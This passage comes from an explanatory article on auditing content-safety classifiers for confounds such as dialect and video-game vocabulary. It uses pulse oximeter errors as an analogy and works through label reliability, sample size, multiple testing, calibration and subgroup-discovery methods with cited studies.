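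When the classifier is a language model that follows written instructions, those instructions are part of the instrument and must stay fixed. Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag". In four of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the swap changed the model's main error from false alarms to missed harm, or the reverse.

Accuracy alone would not show that reversal. In the same benchmark, the language models Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B were about equally accurate, at 82.7% and 79.5%. Gemma wrongly flagged 27.2% of harmless items and missed 7.5% of harmful ones, while Qwen wrongly flagged 15.1% and missed 26.1%. An audit should therefore report both error rates for every subgroup, with the number of items used to calculate each.

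### Reference labels are the weakest step

A few wrong labels can produce a large apparent bias. Suppose the filter flags 4% of harmless messages and 90% of threats, but 5% of the messages that annotators labelled harmless are really threats. The measured false positive rate is then 0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 90%, or 8.3%, about twice the true rate. If annotators overlook threats more often in one subgroup, the audit will show a bias that does not exist. If they share the filter's bias, they will label its false alarms as threats, and the audit will miss the bias.

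The link between annotators' racist beliefs and their toxicity labels is one source of such errors. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate the same 15 posts. Participants' racist beliefs had a correlation of −0.57 with how racist they rated the anti-Black posts. More conservative participants also tended to rate posts in African American English as more toxic. There were only five posts of each kind, but a second study with 571 posts also linked racist beliefs to lower ratings of anti-Black posts. On anti-Black language, scores from Perspective API, a widely used toxicity scorer, matched the ratings of participants with high racist-belief scores better than those of other participants. An audit that used such participants as annotators would have made the scorer look more accurate.

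Having several annotators reduces errors from carelessness but not from shared beliefs. If three people each mislabel 10% of messages, their majority label is wrong on 2.8% when their mistakes are independent and on 10% when they all make the same mistakes. In their second study, Sap and colleagues therefore had six people rate each post: two White conservatives, two White liberals and two Black participants. Recruiting by race alone would have balanced opinions less well, since Black and White participants in the first study gave the anti-Black posts similar average ratings for offensiveness (3.85 and 3.59 out of 5).

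Annotators should not know the classifier's verdict, so that they don't follow it when they label. No annotator should label both messages of a pair, because the difference between them would reveal what the audit is about. Reviewers who receive only flagged messages can infer the verdict, so the auditor should mix in unflagged ones. Blinded annotators should still have the context they need to understand a message. An earlier study found that annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when they knew it was in African American English.

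Language models are a cheaper source of blind labels. Hu had models from two companies relabel 150 items without seeing the existing labels. Cohen's kappa was 0.89 and 0.87 between each model and the existing labels, and 0.92 between the two models. These values are high, but agreement between two models is weak evidence that both are right, since they may have learned the same mistakes. The task was also fairly easy because the models had a written policy to apply.

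Agreement can be far lower when the target needs expert judgement. For a benchmark published in August 2026, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 AI-written research proposals. When one researcher preferred one of two proposals, another agreed only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. The researchers then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them, but discussion alone did not make the labels more reliable. Afterwards, they agreed with colleagues from outside the discussion on 68% of the judgements they held with strong confidence, but on only 49% of all judgements.

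Baig and colleagues kept 92 comparisons in which a strongly confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They estimate that other experts would agree with 77% of these labels. A more direct check gives 83% but covers only 50 of the comparisons. The best AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

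These percentages understate how good the judges are, because some of the labels are wrong. If each comparison has a right answer and equally good experts err independently, 77% agreement means that each expert is right about 87% of the time. Even a perfect model would score only 87% against these labels. For a safety classifier, the auditor should report how often a new annotator agrees with the labels, so that readers know how much of the apparent error could come from wrong labels.

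Keeping only the clear cases makes labels more reliable but removes the borderline messages, where a confound is most likely to change the verdict. The researchers' transcripts suggest that it is better to resolve some disagreements than to drop those messages. Misreadings caused 17% of the disagreements, and more careful reading can correct those. Another 21% came from valuing importance, novelty or feasibility differently. The equivalent problem in an audit is an unclear target, which the auditor has to clarify in the written policy.

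Where possible, the best solution is to set each label by how the test case is built. Kim and colleagues gave each dialect prompt the label of its standard English original. If two messages in a pair mean the same thing but get different verdicts, one verdict must be wrong, even if nobody is sure which. The label only determines whether the error counts as a false alarm or a missed threat. For a monitor of AI agents, an auditor can plant a known attack in one of two otherwise identical tasks. Constructed cases may be easier than real ones, so people still need to label a sample of real messages.

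### How many messages an audit needs

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, note that auditors have had little guidance on how much data they need. For two separate groups with false positive rates p₁ and p₂, a standard approximation gives the number of harmless messages per group as

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

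The 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5%, the accepted chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to a power of 80%, the chance of detecting a difference of the stated size. Telling 4% from 8% takes about 550 harmless messages per group:

7.84 × (0.0384 + 0.0736) / 0.0016 ≈ 549

Telling a 4% false-alarm rate from a 6% one takes about 1,860 harmless messages per group. Large differences need far fewer, and about 40 harmless prompts per group would have been enough to detect the 28-point rise in false alarms for Chicano English. Comparing miss rates requires a separate set of harmful messages. If 5% of real messages are harmful, finding 550 harmful ones takes about 11,000 messages from each group.

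A shortage in one group is hard to make up with data from the other. If the auditor has only 400 harmless messages from the group with the 8% rate, they need about 1,900 from the other group. If they have fewer than about 360 from the 8% group, no amount of data from the other group is enough. Ten rewordings of one message do not count as ten messages, because the filter will probably treat them alike.

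Testing each message in both its original and altered forms reduces the number of messages needed. Suppose the filter flags 5% of harmless messages only in their altered form, 1% only in their original form and 3% in both. The rates are again 8% for altered messages and 4% for originals, but about 290 pairs are enough. Kim and colleagues analysed their prompts with McNemar's test, which is designed for paired data. It ignores pairs in which both forms got the same result and checks whether changes in one direction outnumber changes in the other by more than chance would explain.

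Subasi and Chudziak (2026), in *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, show that dividing a large dataset into groups can leave some of them too small. They used 790 clips to audit their own reconstruction of MTikGuard, a published system that classifies TikTok videos as safe or harmful for children. Only 200 of the clips were safe, with 142 in Vietnamese, 46 in English and 12 whose language software could not identify. The reconstruction wrongly flagged two of the 12 unidentified clips (16.7%) and four of the 46 English clips (8.7%).

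The 8-point gap is very weak evidence of a real difference between groups. The 95% confidence interval for the smallest group ran from 4.7% to 44.8%, and chance alone would produce a difference at least this large more than half the time (p = 0.59). Subasi and Chudziak estimate the power of the comparison at about 11%. They would have needed a true rate of 45–50% in the smallest group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference. By the formula, distinguishing 8.7% from 16.7% takes about 270 safe clips per group.

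They found firmer evidence at an earlier stage of the system, where they could use all 790 clips. Before classification, the system cuts each clip's text to 64 word pieces. The typical Vietnamese clip kept 57% of its text and the typical English clip kept 76%, mainly because the software splits Vietnamese into more pieces. That difference is easy to measure and probably easy to fix, but it may not affect many verdicts, since removing all speech or all on-screen text changed no group's error rate by more than about two points.

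### Testing many confounds at once

An audit with 20 independent tests at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides 5% by the number of tests. Holm's method is less strict but gives the same protection. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

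Subasi and Chudziak ran four tests on the text that went into the system, which shows the method at work:

| Comparison of Vietnamese and English clips | p-value | Holm limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word pieces per character | 0.0003 | 0.0125 | Significant |
| Share of text kept | 0.014 | 0.0167 | Significant |
| Amount of text before cutting | 0.18 | 0.025 | Not significant |
| Whether the clip lost any text | 0.21 | Not reached | Not significant |

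Whether the difference in the share of text kept is significant depends on which tests they corrected together. They also ran six tests on the system's verdicts and corrected those separately. If they had corrected all ten tests together, the threshold for the second-smallest p-value would have been 0.0056, and the difference would not have been significant. Separate corrections are defensible because the tests concern different stages, but the auditor should choose the grouping before seeing the results.

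Correcting for multiple tests also raises the required sample size. Distinguishing a 4% false positive rate from an 8% one with 80% power, at the strictest Holm threshold for ten tests, requires about 930 harmless messages per group. With the same number of messages, an audit that tests only a short list of suspected confounds can therefore detect smaller differences between groups than one that tests every possible confound.

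### Whether a score means the same in every group

Many systems use the score itself, for example to decide which messages a person should review first. The score then needs to be calibrated, which means that about 80% of the messages with a score of 0.8 should really be harmful. This differs from the calibration of an oximeter, which fits the curve in the first place. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the classifier's verdicts into bins by confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the differences:

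ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b and N is the total.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guard models and found most of them overconfident. Even the best had an average ECE of 14.4% on prompts and 11.4% on responses. Newer papers report lower values. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports 8.75% for its own guard, and finds that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard classify well but have less reliable confidence. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* reports 4.3% for a guard that gives only a label, without reasoning first. The benchmarks differ, so these figures can't be used to rank the guards.

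Developers can often reduce overconfidence with temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw score by a constant fitted on separate data. Hu found that this cut the ECE of general-purpose language models by a factor of 2.8 to 6. Temperature scaling doesn't change the verdicts or the order of the scores, so it cannot fix a high miss rate. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE of the five models in the main ranking but missed 54% of harmful items.

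Good calibration overall can also hide poor calibration in a subgroup. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, trained a toxicity classifier on news comments and found an expected calibration error of 1.3% overall. Among comments that mentioned identity groups, the error ranged from 3.9% for those mentioning women to 14.4% for those mentioning Jewish people.

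Part of that pattern may come from sample size. ECE ignores the sign of each difference, so random scatter in small bins adds up instead of cancelling. Even a perfectly calibrated classifier would show some rise in ECE as groups shrank. In this study, ECE rose almost steadily as the groups went from 566 comments about women to 83 about Jewish people. The error rates are stronger evidence of a problem. At the standard threshold, the error rate was about 20 points higher for comments that mentioned white people than for those that mentioned no identity group. Choosing a separate threshold for comments about white people narrowed that gap by only 0.2 points.

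### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

If harm is more common in one group than in another, an imperfect classifier cannot be calibrated within both groups and also treat their harmful and harmless messages alike. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved this for scores. Let p be the share of harmful messages in a group, x the average score of its harmless messages and y the average score of its harmful ones. Calibration within the group requires the average of all scores to equal p:

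(1 − p)x + py = p, so x = (1 − y) × p / (1 − p)

If both groups have the same x and y but different values of p, the equation can hold for both only if y is 1 and x is 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that approximate fairness on all these measures requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal shares of harm between the groups.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reached a similar result for yes-or-no verdicts in a study of tools that predict reoffending. It concerns the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flags that are correct. With FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates, every classifier obeys

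FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV but different values of p, their FPR and FNR cannot both be equal.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which both groups have a threshold of 0.5 and similar PPVs, 73.1% in group A and 68.5% in group B. The false positive rate is 26.7% in group A and 9.3% in group B, and the false negative rate is 28.2% in group A and 52.6% in group B. By Chouldechova's formula, the prevalence p must be about 50% in group A and 30% in group B. Lowering group B's threshold to 0.3 brings its error rates close to group A's, with a false positive rate of 26.9% and a false negative rate of 26.6%. But the formula then gives a PPV of only about 54% in group B, so nearly half of the flags in that group would be wrong.

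The choice of measure depends on what happens after a flag. If the filter blocks messages automatically, unequal false positive rates mean that harmless users in one group have more of their messages blocked. If a reviewer reads the score as a probability, a given score should mean the same probability in every group, or the reviewer will misjudge messages from some groups.

This conflict does not justify a gap found with matched pairs. The two sides of such a test contain the same messages in different forms, so harm is equally common in both. If the false positive rate is higher for messages with game terms, a developer can't attribute the difference to gamers making more threats.

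### A completed entry

The entry below is for the invented filter, and all its figures are illustrative. They come from 600 harmless and 600 threatening pairs, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Column | Entry for violent video-game terms |
|---|---|
| Mechanism | Training examples with "kill" and "shoot" were mostly real threats, so these words raise the score in game talk too |
| Direction of error | Falsely alarming; no clear change in missed threats |
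| Size | Filter version 3, threshold 0.5. False positive rate: 4% with no violent terms, 6% with one, 11% with two and 18% with three. The rise with two terms is 7 points (4.8 to 9.2), against 1 point with two peaceful game terms. In messages under ten words, the rate with two violent terms is 16%. Missed threats: 12% with no game terms and 13% with two violent ones, a rise of 1 point (−0.8 to 2.8). Reference: labels fixed by construction, of which three blinded annotators confirmed 96% |
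| Means of detection | A game title or game terms in the message or the conversation before it |
| Remedy | Send flagged messages with game terms to a model that reads the whole conversation; add harmless and threatening game talk to the training data; repeat the audit after retraining |

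## Whether a list of known confounds can be complete

A confound table can protect users only from the confounds it lists. The FDA's 2025 draft includes a sample warning label for pulse oximeters with 12 factors that may affect accuracy: low oxygen saturation, poor circulation, bright surroundings, movement, cold skin, nail coverings or tattoo ink, injected dyes, anaemia and other blood disorders, smoking, radio interference, pulsing veins and abnormal haemoglobin. A separate warning covers skin tone. The agency states that the sample is not exhaustive.

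The label gives figures only for low saturation, where a reading of 90% may mean a true value of 87% to 93%, and a reading of 80% may mean 75% to 85%. It lists the other 11 factors without the direction or size of the error each one causes, so a reader could not learn from it that carbon monoxide from smoking makes readings falsely high or that methylene blue makes them falsely low.

The label's list of confounds omits cyanide. The omission is defensible because the label is about accuracy, and an oximeter stays roughly accurate in cyanide poisoning. But someone who wanted to know whether the patient's tissues were using oxygen would need cyanide on the list, so people can't judge whether a list is complete until they have decided what quantity they want to know. The label partly guards against omissions with instructions not to rely on the oximeter alone and to watch for signs such as blue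 lips or shortness of breath.

The list also changes over time. In a February 2021 safety notice, the FDA named poor circulation, skin pigmentation, skin thickness, skin temperature, tobacco use and nail polish. The 2025 sample leaves out skin thickness and adds several factors, including dyes and abnormal haemoglobin, which specialists had known about for decades.

### Interference testing in clinical laboratories

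Clinical chemists have a more systematic way to build such lists. *Interference Testing in Clinical Chemistry* (McEnroe, Dimeski and colleagues, 2018) is the third edition of EP07, a guideline that dates from 1986. An interferent is a substance in a sample, such as a drug, that makes the test result wrong. ANSI, the American standards institute, distinguishes this error from random scatter and from differences between test methods. Routine quality checks do not easily reveal interference because it affects only some patients' samples.

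To test whether a substance interferes with a measurement, a chemist divides a sample in two, adds the substance to one half and only its solvent to the other, and measures both halves several times. If the averages differ by more than a limit chosen beforehand, the chemist repeats the test at several concentrations to see how the error grows. An auditor can test a classifier the same way, using matched pairs of messages with one, two or three video-game terms.

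EP07 also has a procedure for interferents that nobody suspected. When a result doesn't fit the patient, the laboratory checks the instrument and the sample, confirms the result, and then looks for a substance that could explain the discrepancy. McEnroe and colleagues want laboratories to report what they find to the manufacturer, so that the next user has a longer list. They do not claim that their list is complete, and in 2018 they moved the tables of test concentrations into a separate supplement so they could update them more often. According to McEnroe's (2018) summary, the guideline leaves out physiological conditions such as pregnancy and environmental ones such as heat and sunlight.

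An operator of a safety classifier could find some of its errors through appeals from users when it blocks their harmless messages. Appeals reveal only false alarms, because people whose harmful messages get through have no reason to report it. The operator has to find those errors by checking samples of unflagged messages.

### What manufacturers and developers disclose

For prescription oximeters, the FDA's draft recommends labelling with much more detail than the sample warnings contain. It should give the average error for each of three skin-tone groups, with confidence intervals, and the ARMS for each range of saturation. It should also describe the volunteers and the strength of their pulse signals.

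The nearest equivalents for AI are model cards and system cards, documents in which developers describe a model or a whole system and its test results. When Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019, they asked developers to report results for each relevant group of people and for combinations of groups. *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (Badhe and Tiwari, 2026) cites a similar argument by Raji and colleagues that developers should document how specific parts of a system affect different subgroups before releasing it.

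To match the oximeter labelling, a model card would need audited error rates for each subgroup. A list of supported languages is not enough, as PolyGuard's poor results in Hindi and Arabic show. Medical AI gives little reason to expect developers to publish these rates without pressure, since few of the public summaries in Zou and colleagues' review reported sex, gender, race or ethnicity.

### A known confound that waited for decades

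Researchers learned of the oximeter's confounds in different ways. The errors caused by carbon monoxide and methaemoglobin can be predicted from absorption spectra, whereas Severinghaus and Koh found the effect of anaemia by accident. Researchers found the effect of skin pigmentation by comparing readings with blood samples, and first reported it nearly 40 years ago, according to the JAMA article that Medical Brief reproduces.

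In 2013 the FDA recommended that manufacturers include at least a few people with dark skin in their tests. MedTech Dive reports that the agency first warned about accuracy problems in 2021, after the Michigan study of hospital records had drawn wide attention. The FDA then convened expert panels in 2022 and 2024. It had planned to publish new draft guidance in fiscal 2024 but did not do so until January 2025. Van Alstin reported in *FDA issues proposed guidance for improving reliability of pulse oximeters* that a final version was expected that year, but Taylor found that the guidance was still a draft in October 2026.

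Disagreement about the size of the error explains part of the delay. Another likely reason is that the people who read the warning could do little about it. A nurse can remove nail polish or wait for a dye to clear, but only a manufacturer can change the light source or the calibration, and hospitals had little data to help them choose a better device. In an article described by Undark, an online science magazine, the law professor Carmel Shachar and colleagues argue that no single actor can solve the problem. They propose market incentives, stronger regulation and a requirement that hospitals adopt improved devices.

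The FDA intends to publish a list of oximeters that have shown comparable performance across skin tones. Undark suggests a list of oximeters that nobody has thoroughly evaluated. This would help people who already own an oximeter, because they cannot tell from the FDA's list whether a missing device failed the test or was never tested.

The remedy column of a confound table should therefore list who can apply each remedy. "Retrain with more dialect examples" doesn't help a moderator who has to decide today whether to trust a flag.

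### Searching for subgroups that nobody listed

Researchers can also look for errors without a list of suspected confounds. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) tests three ways of doing this on models that read X-rays. Hidden stratification means that one label contains unrecognised kinds of case. A model can do badly on one kind while its average performance stays high.

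In schema completion, an expert lists the kinds of case beforehand and labels the test images accordingly. A radiologist did this for a hip fracture detection model, which caught 98.1% of fractures overall but only 90.0% of subtle ones and 91.1% of those in the neck of the thigh bone. The list has the same weakness as a confound table, because the expert can include only what they think of. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues add that a new treatment or disease can make the list obsolete at any time.

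Error auditing starts from the model's mistakes. A radiologist reviewing the errors of a model that detects collapsed lungs noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The model's AUROC was 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without, compared with 0.87 overall. About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test images had a drain, so the overall figure mostly reflected patients already being treated. The untreated patients, for whom the model performed worst, were in the most danger. An expert who reads errors can find an unexpected pattern like this one, but may overlook a pattern that occurs in only a few images.

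The third procedure used an algorithm to cluster the images by the model's internal features, then compared a cluster with many errors to one with few. For collapsed lungs, 17% of the images in the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster, a difference an auditor would easily notice. On X-rays of limbs, the same method failed to separate out degenerative joint disease, which the model detected poorly. The disease appeared in 12% of the images in the high-error cluster and 8% in the low-error one.

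*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) automated more of the search. It uses a model such as CLIP to turn each input into a list of numbers, so that an image and a matching description get similar lists. It then groups inputs that resemble each other and on which the classifier makes similar errors. Finally, it names each group with the phrase closest to it.

To measure how often this works, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test settings, each with a known group on which a classifier did badly. In some they made a kind of image rare in the training data, and in others they added wrong labels or a misleading correlation. Domino found the group in 36% of the settings, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and gave its exact name in 35%. It therefore missed nearly two thirds of the known faults. Newer models may do better, but real faults may be harder to find, because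 each group in the experiment matched a category that somebody had already labelled.

### Auditing many overlapping groups

A filter can treat every listed group equally and still fail on a combination. Suppose an auditor tests equal numbers of harmless messages of four kinds and finds these false positive rates:

| | Short messages | Long messages |
|---|---|---|
| Dialect | 10% | 0% |
| Standard English | 0% | 10% |

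The rate is 5% for dialect, standard English, short messages and long messages, so an audit of one property at a time would find nothing wrong. Michael Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral boundaries to favour a party. Their paper *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017) proposes a way to detect it.

Checking every combination separately soon becomes impractical. If a group's definition can require, exclude or ignore each of ten properties, there are 59,048 groups besides the one that contains everybody. Kearns and colleagues turn the search into a prediction problem. The auditor takes only the harmless messages and trains a second model to predict from their properties which ones the filter flagged. If that model does better than guessing, the messages it picks out form a group with an unusual false positive rate. If no model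 of that type can do better than guessing, no group that such a model can define has a large excess of false positives.

They proved that finding an unfair group is as hard as this kind of prediction (weak agnostic learning). The worst cases are computationally intractable, but ordinary learning methods often work in practice. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes how the same search can guide training. An auditing algorithm finds the group with the worst violation, a learning algorithm adjusts the classifier, and the two steps repeat. The paper also reports that in experiments from 2019, common methods for making classifiers fair often equalised the rates for single properties but left substantial gaps for combinations of properties.

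Kearns and colleagues define the size of a violation as the gap between the group's rate and the overall rate, multiplied by the group's share of the data. This weighting keeps the auditor from chasing chance results in tiny groups. It also means that a 30-point excess in a group that makes up 1% of harmless messages counts the same as a 1-point excess in a group that makes up 30%, so the filter could pass despite a high error rate for a small minority.

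Multicalibration, which Ursula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, applies a similar search to the scores. Suppose 1% of messages are short dialect messages with a score of 0.8, but only 60% of those are harmful. The algorithm lowers their scores to 0.6 and looks for the next group whose scores are wrong. This reduces the average squared error over all messages by 0.01 × 0.2², or 0.0004. Because that error starts at 1 or less and cannot fall below 0, the algorithm can make at most 2,500 corrections of this size. At the end, a score means roughly the same thing in every group that the search can define. Multicalibration does not remove the conflict between calibration and equal error rates.

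### What these searches miss

All these methods compare the classifier with labels, so they cannot find errors that the annotators also make. Labels are also scarcest for the rare kinds of harm where a missed case may matter most.

A search can only find groups that its features can describe. An auditor who records only length and dialect cannot discover that a filter fails on messages that quote an insult to reject it. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) makes the same point about medical images, where the important failures do not always match the information developers have about each patient.

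Using features learned by a model avoids the need to write properties by hand, but those features may leave out the confound. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that developers train deep networks to ignore irrelevant variation, such as differences in how a hospital took an image. Clustering by such a network's features may then mix good and bad images together. This argument is not decisive, because variation that a network fully ignores would not cause its errors. It applies best when the auditor uses one model's features to look for another model's errors.

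Chance can produce convincing groups too. If a classifier has a 5% error rate everywhere and an auditor divides the test data into 100 groups of 50 examples, about four groups will show an error rate of 12% or more. The auditor should therefore test a discovered group on new examples before adding it to the table.

### Why classifiers are harder to cover than oximeters

The list of substances that can disturb an oximeter is open-ended because chemists keep making new drugs and dyes, but these substances can act in only a limited number of ways. Unless the device is broken, a measurement error has to come from the pulsing or steady part of the red or infrared signal, or from the curve that converts R to saturation. An engineer can check each of these sources without knowing which drug the next patient will take.

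A text classifier has no such short list of routes. Its input can be any text in any language, and rare kinds of text are hard to sample. If one message in 10,000 is of a certain kind, a random sample of 3,000 messages has only a 26% chance of containing one. Collecting 550 harmless examples of that kind for an audit would take at least 5.5 million messages. An auditor can write the examples instead, but only after thinking of that kind of message.

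Without a known mechanism, it is also hard to generalize from a listed confound to untested cases. An auditor cannot tell from a filter's error on "kill the second boss" how it will treat "nuke the server".

Retraining a classifier can make an old entry in the list wrong. Medical devices raise the same problem. Under the FDA's draft guidance, a significant change to an oximeter's algorithm, sensor or software inputs will probably require a new application to sell it. American law also lets a manufacturer ask the FDA to approve a plan for changes in advance, and then make those changes without applying again. A similar plan for a classifier could specify which tests each new version must pass before release.

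Classifiers are easier to retest than oximeters. An oximeter study needs volunteers and arterial blood, while an auditor can run old test messages through a new classifier at little cost. Twenty rows with 290 matched pairs each come to 11,600 messages. The auditor has to keep these messages out of the training data, because a developer could otherwise remove the errors on them and leave similar errors in place. Each row should carry a date and the classifier's version so that readers can tell when it is out of date. Retesting still covers only the confounds already in the table.

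People trying to get harmful text past a filter may also change how they write once they learn what it misses, whereas a patient's haemoglobin does not change in response to published research.

Another possible reply is to trust the classifier only in conditions where someone has tested it. According to the FDA's sample label, accuracy is not typically verified below a true saturation of 70%. A classifier tested only in English could send text in other languages to a human reviewer instead of scoring it. This works when the untested condition is easy to recognise. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification* reports that methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs catch obvious outliers but have difficulty detecting subtle changes that also make a model less accurate. A classifier could therefore abstain on Arabic and still give confident but wrong scores to English slang it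 has never encountered.

### Exceptions written as bounded rules

Organisations often have a language model classify messages by applying a written policy, but the policy rarely explains how to handle quoted insults or reclaimed slurs. Badhe and Tiwari leave the policy and the classifier unchanged and add about ten rules, which the classifier receives with each message. A stronger model writes these rules after reading the classifier's errors on up to 480 labelled examples.

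Each rule includes a condition for when it applies and one for when it doesn't. Under one rule, the classifier treats identity terms as harmless in friendly talk within a group or in replies that condemn bigotry, but not when the post expresses hostility towards the group. Within each section of the policy, the classifier has to check exceptions before rules that identify violations. It also names the rule it used, so the researchers can count how many errors each rule corrects and how many correct decisions it turns into errors. They keep reliable rules, delete unnecessary ones and have the stronger model revise doubtful ones.

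They tested the method on two collections of social media posts and one of consumer contracts. In the table, the subgroup false positive rate for posts is the share of non-hateful posts about selected groups that the classifier labelled hate speech. For contracts, it is the share of lawful clauses on selected topics that the classifier wrongly flagged.

| Test data | Accuracy | Errors corrected | New errors | Subgroup false positive rate |
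|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain (500 posts) | 60.2% to 68.6% | 79 | 37 | 40.9% to 16.8% |
| SBIC.v2 (350 posts) | 73.1% to 80.0% | 49 | 25 | 7.4% to 18.5% |
| Unfair-ToS (350 contract clauses) | 75.1% to 85.7% | 46 | 9 | 19.2% to 9.8% |

False positives on HateXplain fell substantially, from 56 of 137 posts to 23, but the improvement was uneven. None remained for posts about women and refugees, while the classifier still mislabelled seven of the 11 non-hateful posts about Jewish people, down from nine.

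On SBIC.v2, false positives rose from two to five of 27 posts. These counts are too small to establish a real increase, but the method could produce one. Most of the original errors were missed hate, so the stronger model wrote more rules for finding violations. When choosing between sets of rules, the researchers also penalised an increase in subgroup false positives only if it exceeded 10 points. An organisation that cares most about false alarms could set a stricter limit.

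Many of the rules are less reliable than the overall results might suggest. Only one of the ten rules for HateXplain met the researchers' standard for being kept unchanged, which included being right on at least 80% of the posts the classifier applied it to. One exception rule was right on only 30 of 63 posts, although it also removed 14 false positives. Badhe and Tiwari accept that the classifier's own report of which rule it used does not prove that the rule determined the verdict.

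The method needs labelled examples and a record of which groups each post mentions, so it misses the same kinds of errors as other searches. It can write an exception for an error that appears in its 480 examples, but it has no evidence about errors that don't appear there.

The rules did carry over to other classifiers. Badhe and Tiwari gave the HateXplain rules to two models that had not been used to write them, and the subgroup false positive rate fell from 48.9% to 33.6% for Gemma 4 and from 54.7% to 26.3% for GLM-5.2. An exception can therefore remain useful after a change of model. But the remaining error was up to twice the original classifier's 16.8%, so the size column still needs a new measurement for each model.
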